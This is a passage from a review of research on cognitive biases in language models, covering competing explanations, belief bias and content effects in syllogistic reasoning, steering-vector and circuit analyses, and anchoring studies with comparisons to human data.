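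Opedal's results count against the claim that post-training creates every bias, because base models also had trouble with misleading wording and comparisons. When the models wrote a chain of thought, the effects were generally larger in the instruction-tuned versions, as expected if post-training enlarges biases. This pattern did not appear when the models answered directly. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training more clearly, Itzhak and colleagues later used cross-tuning, in which two pretrained models swap instruction datasets.

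### The biases are artifacts of the test

A model may give biased answers because it reacts to details of a test item that have nothing to do with the bias being measured, such as the famous name in the Linda problem or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Such a model can get a high bias score without any general tendency to misjudge probabilities or risks. Bowen Jiang and colleagues, who are among the main advocates of this explanation, use the term token bias for a model's dependence on particular words or names that don't matter to the problem.

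Results on famous problems are especially suspect, because a model may have memorized the answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on well-known logic puzzles and on altered versions that were meant to be trivial. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered ones, often because they gave the original answer. GPT-3 did something similar when Binz and Schulz changed their vignettes.

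Memorized answers also come from human text, so this explanation overlaps with the first, but the two differ on what the model has learned. If it has picked up a general human tendency, the bias should also appear in unfamiliar problems. If it has only learned to react to certain words, changing those words should make the bias disappear.

### Scale and reasoning training remove the biases

One explanation is that biases are ordinary failures of capability, which developers will remove as they build larger models and train them to reason. On the bat-and-ball problem, for example, a weak model may fail at the algebra and give the number that comes most readily, while a stronger one works out the answer. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues made the best-known case for this explanation after giving such problems to successive OpenAI models.

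Recent results on probability problems give the view some support. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models averaged 96% on standard exercises but only 59% on counterintuitive problems, many of which needed only elementary probability. Models generally did better on the counterintuitive problems when they reasoned explicitly.

More reasoning does not always reduce bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between options. Their tendency to favour an option because of its position became 3 to 15 times stronger in three of the models and reversed direction in the fourth. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) found that a reasoning model's initial guess can still influence it when it checks its work, even if it has followed a correct procedure.

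The capability view also applies more easily to beliefs than to preferences. A stronger model can calculate a probability more accurately, but no calculation shows how much risk it should accept. In Bini's experiments, newer and larger models were more rational about beliefs but less rational about preferences.

### The answers are reasonable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that some alleged biases of language models may be reasonable responses, partly because test questions leave out a lot of information. If someone asks a manager whether she intends to allocate more than 74% of a budget, the number may be a hint about what is normal. In the test, the experimenter chose the number arbitrarily, but the question doesn't include that information.

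Another reason is that computation is limited. A shortcut that usually works can be better than an exact method that is slow or unreliable. In the cipher example, "own" is a better guess than "owl" when the decoding is uncertain, because sentences about building a bridge of one's own are far more common. McCoy and colleagues note that favoring the more likely word is also useful when a text contains typos.

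*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) offers some indirect support for the view that the biases are not errors. It describes a small model pretrained on arithmetic problems designed to resemble the calculations behind real decisions. The model predicted human choices better than many traditional psychological models did. Human-like patterns of choice may therefore come from learning to calculate with realistic numbers, without any human writing to imitate, which counts somewhat against the view that models simply copy biases from text. But predicting people's choices well doesn't make those choices reasonable, so the result doesn't show that the biases are not errors.

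### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts, in its simplest form, for five kinds of test.

| Explanation | Base models | Reworded items | Larger models | Longer reasoning | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Already biased | Bias remains if the new wording is also natural | Bias stays or grows, because larger models predict human text better | Bias shrinks at most partly | Towards what people usually write |
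| Post-training | Little or no bias if post-training creates it, weaker bias if it enlarges it | Bias remains | No consistent effect of size | Depends on what the training rewarded | Towards answers that raters and example responses favour |
| Test artifact | Depends on the item | Bias disappears or changes direction | No consistent effect | No consistent effect | No consistent direction across varied items |
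| Limited capability | Biased if the model is weak | Bias remains in weak models | Bias shrinks | Bias shrinks | Towards the easy answer, or random in very weak models |
| Reasonable response | Biased if information or computation is limited | Bias shrinks if the new wording supplies the missing information | Bias shrinks only if computation was the limit | Bias shrinks only if computation was the limit | Towards what is usually right |

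No single test can settle which explanation is right. If a base model already shows a bias, post-training did not create it, but the bias could still come from human text, limited capability or a flawed item. Errors that run opposite to people's, such as the tendency of Kraishan's models to choose the gamble on loss-aversion items, are hard to explain as imitation. But post-training might have reversed a bias that the base models had, so the human-text explanation could still be right.

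Several of these explanations can apply to the same bias. A model might learn a bias from human text, post-training might enlarge it, and reasoning training might then reduce it. The answer might also be reasonable, since the origin of a bias does not determine whether it is a mistake.

Other combinations can't apply to the same bias. Post-training can't create a bias that the base model already has. If a score is purely an artifact of the test, there is no general bias for the other explanations to explain. If a model's answer is a reasonable response to a question that omits a fact, greater capability should not change the answer, because reasoning can't supply the missing fact.

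Different biases can also have different explanations. In Opedal's experiments, the same models that shared children's trouble with misleading wording mostly did not share their trouble with carrying digits in arithmetic.

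## Belief bias and content effects in logical reasoning

People reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is identical. Psychologists call this a content effect. The best-known example is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable or reject it because the conclusion is not.

### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

Most experiments on belief bias use syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises, each linking two groups, with one group in common, and a conclusion that links the other two. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. A valid syllogism can have false premises and therefore an absurd conclusion, and an invalid one can have a conclusion that everyone knows is true.

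Evans, Barston and Pollard (*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, 1983) used the same few words to write arguments for all four combinations of valid or invalid logic and believable or unbelievable conclusions. The last column shows how often people accepted each kind.

| Kind | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
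| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

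The first argument is valid because if no cigarettes are inexpensive, the addictive things that are inexpensive can't be cigarettes. The third has a true conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises. They could still be true in a world where the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and the conclusion would then be false.

Evans and colleagues asked 24 students to each judge four arguments on different topics. They embedded the premises in short passages written like news articles and told the students to assume that everything in the passages was true. The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief favoured the same answer, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted.

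Validity did not affect how often the students accepted believable conclusions, but it raised their acceptance of unbelievable ones by 38 points. One explanation is that people accept a believable conclusion without much thought and examine an unbelievable one more closely. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes this theory and several rivals. One rival theory is that people rely on belief only when a conclusion is consistent with the premises but does not follow from them. This does not easily explain the results for valid arguments in this experiment, where belief still made a difference of 46 points.

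### The selection task

Wason's card task, which GPT-3 solved in its classic form, shows a different content effect. People choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. If the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the right choice is D and 7, but people tend to choose D and 3. Turning over the 3 would help to test whether every 3 has a D behind it, which the rule does not require. In one study, even mathematics students and professional mathematicians got fewer than half of such abstract problems right.

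People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. For example, the rule might be that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, with cards that stand for customers and show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people then correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. However, several studies found that people did badly even with rules that seemed plausible.

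### People and models on the same problems

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) compares people and language models on the same three kinds of problem. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers. They tested five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (an instruction-tuned PaLM 2), and GPT-3.5. They determined each model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, after correcting for how probable each answer was regardless of the problem.

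The easiest task was to complete a comparison. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models had to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second is correct, although the first is true in the real world. Both groups got most of these right, and the team found no significant effect of believability on accuracy in either, though accuracy was so high that there was little room for one. However, the probabilities the models assigned showed that they were less confident when the correct answer contradicted common knowledge.

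The second task was to judge syllogisms, and the people and all five models showed belief bias. As in the 1983 experiment, the main error was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. Validity affected the judgments of the people and three of the models more when the conclusion was unbelievable. The other two models, Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2, showed no such difference and judged mostly by content.

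The selection task was the hardest. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. An earlier version of the paper, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), reports that the first group of people did so badly that the team recruited a second group and offered them a bonus for good answers. The bonus made no significant difference, and people overall did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance, but only when the rule was realistic.

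The models generally did better than people on this task and benefited more from realistic rules. The benefit was statistically significant in three models and just short of significant in the other two. People tended to make the mistake of choosing the two cards that the rule mentions, such as D and 3. The models did this less often but were more likely to choose a card like F, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. Some of this difference in errors came from the scoring method, since the models' errors looked more human in some cases without the correction for probable answers.

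The content effects remained when the team removed the instructions, added worked examples or changed the scoring. Larger models were more accurate but did not necessarily have smaller content effects, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference.

Syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, even among those with the same validity and believability. Models were also more confident about the comparisons and syllogisms that people answered quickly. People and models therefore share more than an average bias, although the errors on the card task suggest that they don't solve the problems in the same way.

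Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the effects. Models may copy the poor inferences that people write down. Alternatively, they may learn to rely on whether a conclusion is believable because most of the text they have to predict is believable, much as people may rely on believability because it is usually a good guide in everyday life. Both effects would come from human text, but only the first requires the text to contain human errors of logic. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and the team proposes changing the training data to test them.

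Content effects also appear outside syllogisms and card tasks. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested models on inferences about what is obligatory or permitted and about what is certain or possible. Some problems fitted common sense, while others contradicted it, such as those that began by denying any obligation to care for one's children. A third set used invented words. The models showed human-like content effects in both kinds of reasoning.

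An influential explanation of why people find the drinking-age rule easier is that the human mind has special mechanisms for social rules. Ozeki and colleagues found that models were not consistently better at reasoning about obligations than about certainty. This suggests that models don't share the advantage that psychologists commonly attribute to people, even though believability affects both.

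### Syllogisms without beliefs

People also make systematic errors on syllogisms when their beliefs don't favor any answer. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) looked for the same errors in models. Their syllogisms were about groups with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so the results show how well models handle the logic but don't measure belief bias.

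Each premise in a syllogism uses one of four forms ("all", "some", "no" or "some are not") and can mention its two groups in either order. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible pairs of premises. Of these, 27 imply a conclusion about the two groups that don't appear together in a premise. For the other 37, the correct response is "nothing follows".

Eisape and colleagues compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people from an earlier online experiment. All four were base models prompted to think step by step. On the 27 premise pairs that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. Accuracy generally rose with size, but the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest.

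The models almost never answered "nothing follows", which is the correct answer for the other 37 pairs, so their accuracy on those was close to zero. A model that gets 75% of the 27 right and none of the 37 is right on only about 32% of all 64. People are also reluctant to say that nothing follows, but much less so. The claim that the larger models were more logical than people therefore holds only for syllogisms that have a conclusion. Eisape and colleagues found that a different prompt could get the models to answer "nothing follows", so the original prompt was partly responsible.

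The models made some of the same errors as people. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The correct conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, which people gave only 3% of the time. People usually give different answers to the syllogisms they get wrong, but in cases like this one they nearly all choose the same wrong answer. The three syllogisms on which people agreed most strongly on a wrong answer were also outliers for the PaLM 2 models. Across all 27 syllogisms, the larger models matched this human pattern of errors more closely than the smaller ones.

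Like people, the models were also sensitive to order. When the premises run from A to B and then from B to C, people prefer conclusions that run from A to C, although the order makes no logical difference. All four models showed this preference somewhat more strongly than people did.

These results give mixed support to the idea that models learn their errors from human text. The hardest syllogisms for the PaLM 2 models were all hard for people too, as the idea predicts. But the larger models also solved several syllogisms that most people get wrong. Eisape and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may have learned better reasoning from the computer code in their training data. In preliminary results, Llama 2's errors were less human-like. Its overall accuracy was similar to people's, but it struggled with some syllogisms that people find easy.

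### Measuring the content effect

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses a single number to compare belief bias across newer models. In a 2024 paper with Albert Gatt, Bertolazzi and Bernardi had found that models choosing among several conclusions favoured the plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. The 2025 team turned the material from that paper into 1,280 syllogisms for models to label valid or invalid. The syllogisms covered all 64 pairs of premises and used related groups such as labradors, dogs and canines. A syllogism counted as plausible if its conclusion was true in the real world.

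The content effect (CE) compares a model's accuracy on the four kinds of syllogism:

CE = ½[(A_VP − A_VI) + (A_II − A_IP)]

Here A is accuracy. The first letter of each subscript shows whether the arguments are valid (V) or invalid (I), and the second shows whether their conclusions are plausible (P) or implausible (I). The first difference measures how much a plausible conclusion helps the model recognise a valid argument. The second measures how much an implausible conclusion helps it recognise an invalid one.

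Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had these accuracies:

- 100% on valid arguments with plausible conclusions
- 60.92% on valid arguments with implausible conclusions
- 98.04% on invalid arguments with implausible conclusions
- 67.50% on invalid arguments with plausible conclusions

Its content effect was therefore ½[(1 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = 0.348, meaning the model was on average about 35 percentage points more accurate when plausibility favoured the right answer. With a chain of thought, the effect fell to 0.096.

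A model that judged arguments only by plausibility would score 1, while one that called every argument valid would score 0, even though it also ignored the logic. The percentages from the 1983 experiment give ½[(0.92 − 0.46) + (0.92 − 0.08)] = 0.65, so those students were more biased by this measure than any of the models. The comparison is rough because the students judged only two forms of syllogism, presented within prose passages.

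The table below shows the content effect for all ten models. The figures come from the paper's appendix, which gives 0.095 rather than 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B with a chain of thought.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.017 |
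| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 0.104 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | −0.006 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 0.021 |

All ten models were biased when they answered directly. A chain of thought reduced the bias in nine of them, often to almost nothing. It did not reduce the bias of Qwen3-32B, which was already small.

### How plausibility gets into judgments of validity

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model represents a concept in a simple way, moving the point along a particular direction should strengthen or weaken that concept.

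To find the direction for validity, the team recorded the activations at the last token before each answer. They averaged the activations for all the arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first:

v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid

This is called the difference-in-means method. The team sorted the arguments by the model's answers, whether or not they were correct, because they wanted to know what the model treated as valid. They used the same method to find a plausibility direction, asking the model whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true or false.

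They next tested whether these directions affected the answers. Adding the validity direction to the activations should push the model towards "valid", and subtracting it should push it towards "invalid". A direction used like this is called a steering vector. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, steering against the model's original answers changed nearly all of them, for both validity and plausibility. In the early layers, it changed almost none.

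The validity and plausibility directions were similar. In the two models that the paper examines most closely, their cosine similarity was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. As a control, the team found directions for whether a request was harmless and whether one category included another. The cosine similarity between these directions and the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

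If the plausibility and validity directions overlap, steering along one should also affect judgments about the other. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by applying the plausibility vector to the validity task and the validity vector to the plausibility task. Steering worked in both directions. In nine of the ten models, a vector from one task could change more than 75% of the answers on the other in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it changed about half. People show a similar two-way influence. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes how they also make more errors about whether a conclusion is believable when its validity conflicts with its believability.

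Cross-steering is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism because it involves changing the activations directly, not just observing a correlation. The control tasks also make it unlikely that any two binary tasks would give similar directions. But "valid" and "true" are both words of agreement, so the shared part might represent something more general, such as approval of a statement, rather than a specific confusion between logic and fact.

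The team also tested whether models with more similar directions were more biased. They used up to three wordings of each prompt, with and without a chain of thought, which gave 57 combinations of model and prompt. They then fitted a regression that predicted the content effect from the similarity of the two directions and the type of prompt, with a separate baseline for each model. The coefficient for similarity was β = 0.557 (p = 0.017), so a 0.1 increase in similarity went with a content effect about 0.056 higher. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.100 to 1.014, and it rests on only ten models from three families.

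### The debiasing vector

Finally, the team tried to remove the bias by pushing the activations away from plausibility. They subtracted the average activations over the whole plausibility task from the average over the whole validity task. The resulting vector should point from judging facts towards judging logic. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the activations at one late layer while the model judged validity. They chose the layer and multiplier that worked best among several they tried, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

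In Qwen2.5-32B, the vector reduced the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%, so the model must have corrected some errors while making new ones.

The paper reports a much larger gain in accuracy for Qwen3-14B, from 86.54% to 96.70%, with the content effect falling from 0.213 to 0.043. The 96.70% is doubtful because the paper's main results table gives the same figure for this model with a chain of thought and no steering. In that table, it is the average of the four accuracies listed above it (95.31, 99.10, 92.50 and 99.90), although the appendix gives 98.47% for the same chain-of-thought test. The repeated figure could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the gain from steering needs confirmation. Marco Valentino and colleagues have also used steering to reduce content effects, with a more fine-grained method.

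### What the overlap leaves unexplained

Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why a chain of thought helps. The similarity of the validity and plausibility directions was not significantly different with and without a chain of thought (p = 0.625), and cross-steering still worked. If the overlap between the two causes the bias, a chain of thought might be expected to reduce it. In the regression, answering directly raised the predicted content effect by 0.188 at the same similarity. At a similarity of 0.6, the predicted effect is about 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 with a chain of thought.

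Writing out a chain of thought may reduce belief bias by settling most cases clearly enough that plausibility no longer changes the answer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the activations for many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small shift due to plausibility could change the answer. With a chain of thought, the activations formed tighter groups further from the boundary. Testing this explanation would require following the activations through the whole chain of thought, but the study covered only the last token before the answer.

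The study also doesn't show why the two directions overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect the training text is the cause, but they did not examine any training data. When people write down a valid argument, its premises are usually true, so its conclusion is true as well. A model that rarely sees valid arguments with false premises gets little training signal for distinguishing "valid" from "true". This version of the human-text explanation works even if people reason well, as long as they argue mostly about things they believe. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer valid arguments from false premises and compare how much their two directions overlap.

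### A circuit for syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) took a more detailed look at a much smaller model, GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters). They gave it the simplest kind of syllogism with the last word missing: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeded if it gave C a higher probability than B.

Kim and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of components that performs a particular task. The components were attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. To find the important ones, the team changed a term in the premises so that the argument no longer worked, then restored the original activations one head at a time and measured how much each restoration brought back the right answer.

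The process they found has four stages:

1. Some early heads recognise that "all A are" has appeared before and favour B, the word that followed it in the first premise. This is the wrong answer.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head in a middle layer uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where it becomes the most probable next word.

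The model thus starts with a mistake and corrects it. Kim and colleagues point out that a human expert doesn't apply rules of logic this way. Their test also can't show that the model understands "all", because the model can pass it just by suppressing the repeated word.

The team then tested whether the circuit also handled real words, using some arguments with true premises and others with false ones, such as "All people are blond". Removing the circuit worsened performance in every case, so the circuit was necessary. Keeping the circuit and disabling all other heads restored performance for letters and true premises, but not for false ones.

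This result doesn't quite support Kim and colleagues' interpretation that heads carrying knowledge of the world interfere with the circuit. If the other heads only pushed the model towards believable answers, disabling them should have helped with false premises, but the model did worse without them.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that knowledge affects the answer. The first term, A, does not affect whether C or B is correct. When the team replaced it with a different letter, the average gap between the model's raw scores for C and B stayed the same, but a different word shrank the gap by 0.66 on average, although the size of the change varied widely between arguments.

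The team found similar suppression in several other small models, and fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium on argumentative text left the pattern almost unchanged, which suggests that it comes from pretraining. The effect of false premises varied more across models. Llama 3.2 1B did better with true premises, as people do, completing 81% of those arguments correctly and 70% of those with false premises. Pythia 410M, a small research model, did better with false premises, completing 51% of those arguments correctly and 40% of those with true ones.

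## Anchoring on irrelevant numbers

Belief bias comes from what a model or person already knows, whereas anchoring comes from a number in the question itself.

### The human experiments

In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

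In the two-step anchoring procedure, people compare a quantity with the anchor before they estimate it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues showed in 1996 that merely seeing an irrelevant number can shift an estimate, even without the comparison.

Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman described people as adjusting too little from the anchor. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that the anchor affects which facts come to mind, an effect called selective accessibility. Someone who considers whether the figure is above 65% thinks of reasons why it might be, such as how many African countries there are, and then bases the estimate on those reasons.

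If anchoring happens because people adjust too little, trying harder should reduce it. But if it happens because the anchor brings one-sided facts to mind, an explanation called selective accessibility, people who try harder may just rely on those facts more carefully. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that incentives and warnings do not reliably reduce anchoring, which favours selective accessibility.

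Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the usual measure of anchoring in 1995:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index for the wheel experiment is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates move as far as the anchors do. According to Huang and colleagues, people usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

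*Anchors in the Machine* tested six small models with the same two anchors but asked about other groups of countries. The typical shift was 7.17 percentage points, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.13. This is only loosely comparable to the human figure, because the human figure comes from one question and the models' figure from several different ones.

### Strong models that follow a forecast

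Lou and Sun make the main case that strong models are subject to anchoring in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). They used 62 questions from an online forecasting game, for which Taha Yasseri and Jannie Reher had already collected human answers. One question was what the temperature in Ottawa would be at 1 pm on Sunday. The control prompt gave the temperature at the same time the previous Sunday, 68°F. Each of the two anchored prompts added a prediction from someone at the game, either "Tom" (60°F) or "Sally" (76°F).

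Twelve of the questions used these predictions, which Lou and Sun call expert hints. Most of the other questions used true figures as anchors, such as a share's lowest or highest price on one day the week before.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were each asked every version 30 times. On all 12 questions with expert hints, all three models' answers moved towards the hint. On a question with the same values as the Ottawa example, GPT-4's answers averaged 75.7°F with one prediction and 60.9°F with the other, even when it reasoned step by step.

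Lou and Sun also asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to state general principles first, to reflect on their answers, or to ignore the hint. None of these removed the effect. Without any countermeasure, the gap between GPT-4's answers under the two hints was typically 92% of the gap between the hints. When GPT-4 was told to ignore the hint, it was 91%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95% and 97%. The instruction to ignore the hint may have failed partly because it described the hint as containing an expert's answer.

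Showing GPT-4 both hints at once did bring it back towards its original answers when one hint was too high and the other too low. In the temperature example, it then answered 68.5°F. But GPT-4 could have done this by averaging the hints, so the result doesn't show that it had stopped relying on them.

Lou and Sun conclude that stronger models are anchored more consistently. Their results support this for the direction of the shifts, but the stronger models also shifted less. They count 11 cases out of 162 where a model moved away from the anchor, and 9 of these came from GPT-3.5, whose answers also varied the most. On the 42 questions that used true figures as anchors and included a relevant background fact, their detailed results show a median shift of about 45% of the gap between the anchors for GPT-3.5, 21% for GPT-4 and 13% for GPT-4o.

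The study also allows a rare comparison with people on the same questions. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the human players.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on a new dataset, SynAnchors. They designed it partly in response to earlier tests such as CBEval (a 2024 benchmark of several biases), which they criticise for not following psychologists' procedures.

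Sixty of the questions use the two-step procedure. In one, the model must say whether avocado farming uses more or less than 10.85 billion cubic meters of water a year, and then estimate the amount. The other forty put an unrelated number before the question. One prompt mentions 514 notifications on a phone and then asks how many centimeters the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. The team chose obscure facts so that models could not recall the answers.

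They asked each question up to 100 times per condition. A two-step question counted as anchored if the difference between the answers given after the high and low anchors was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. A question with an unrelated number counted if the number changed the answer significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Average index, two-step | Anchored, two-step | Anchored, unrelated number |
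|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Larger models were clearly less affected by unrelated numbers. The evidence that reasoning helps is much weaker. GPT-4o was anchored on 22 of the 60 two-step questions, Qwen3 on 20 and DeepSeek-R1 on 19. These models also differ in many ways besides reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o with unrelated numbers.

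The measure for unrelated numbers also doesn't account for the direction of the change. If a model gave a lower estimate after seeing a high number, the question would still count as anchored. The last column therefore shows how often an unrelated number changed the answer, and some of those changes may not have been towards that number.

### Negotiating a price

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models negotiate over 161 items from an online marketplace. In one condition, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. They measured the effect by how much worse the buyer did.

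In one negotiation over an apartment, the buyer's target was $1,530 and the seller's was $2,550. From these targets, the team's formula gives a maximum acceptable price for the buyer of $2,244. The buyer's utility is 1 at its target price, 0 at its maximum and negative above that:

utility = (2,244 − price)/(2,244 − 1,530)

When the seller opened at $2,550, the two GPT-4o models settled on $2,150, which gave the buyer a utility of 0.13. When the seller opened at $2,750, they settled on $2,450, and the buyer's utility was 0.42 lower, at −0.29.

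Over 322 negotiations per condition, the average loss was 0.41 for Qwen2.5 and 0.26 for QwQ, a reasoning model developed from Qwen2.5. This pair is a better test of reasoning training than two unrelated models. But o1 lost 0.40, slightly more than GPT-4o's 0.38. It did better than GPT-4o only when the team warned the buyer about the seller's strategy, which reduced the losses to 0.20 for o1 and 0.32 for GPT-4o. The abstract's claim that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring therefore holds for both reasoning models when the buyer is warned, but only for QwQ otherwise.

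The buyers may not have been making a mistake, because a seller's first offer is normally a clue to what the seller will accept. The instruction may also have made the seller tougher throughout the negotiation, in which case the first offer was not the only cause of the higher price.

### Whether the studies conflict

The studies used the word "anchor" for quite different things:

| Study | Anchor | Quantity to estimate | Most capable models |
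|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and Sun | Someone's forecast or a related true figure | Future events | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Huang and colleagues, two-step | Number in a "higher or lower" question | Mostly obscure facts, some everyday judgments | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B |
| Huang and colleagues, unrelated number | Number such as a count of phone notifications | Obscure measurements | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B |
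| Takenami and colleagues | Seller's opening offer | Price of an item for sale | o1, QwQ |

These differences explain most of the conflict. Lou and Sun found the strongest and most persistent effect with forecasts attributed to a person, which a sensible forecaster might use. Huang and colleagues found the weakest effect when they gave strong models obviously irrelevant numbers. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which followed the forecasts almost completely but changed its answer substantially on only about one in eight questions with an unrelated number. The studies also agree on the effect of model size, since the stronger models in Lou and Sun's study changed their answers less when the anchors were true figures.

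The studies also differ in how much a model could know about the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident and remained susceptible when they were not, whether or not they were right. A larger model may therefore be less anchored on SynAnchors simply because it has a better idea of the answer, even if it can't recall the exact figure. This advantage is smaller for future events, which no model can have memorised.

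The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether reasoning helps. Lou and Sun found that asking for a chain of thought didn't help, while Takenami and colleagues found that QwQ did better than the model it came from. Both results can be right, because Lou and Sun tested no reasoning models, and asking GPT-4 to think step by step is different from training a model to reason.

### How an anchor acts inside a model

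Some researchers have tried to trace the effect of the anchor instead of just measuring the answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Felipe Valencia-Clavijo used a method from game theory that treats the parts of a prompt like members of a team and measures how much each contributes.

He divided each prompt into four fields: the scene (such as a wheel stopping), the comparison, the request for an estimate and the anchor. He then removed the fields in every possible combination and recorded the log-probability of each answer from 0% to 100%. The anchor's contribution to an answer y is its Banzhaf value:

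β(y) = ⅛ Σ [log P(y | S and anchor) − log P(y | S)]

The sum runs over the eight possible sets S of the other three fields. Shapley values average the same kind of difference but weight each set according to its size. Other researchers have calculated them for individual prompt tokens.

High anchors usually raised the models' estimates, but the anchor's Banzhaf value did not always rise, and in GPT-Neo-125M it often fell. This mismatch is weak evidence about anchoring, because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the values over all 101 answers. If an anchor makes high answers more probable and low ones less probable, the estimate rises but the average may not change. The average can also rise while the estimate stays the same, if the anchor makes every answer more probable by the same factor.

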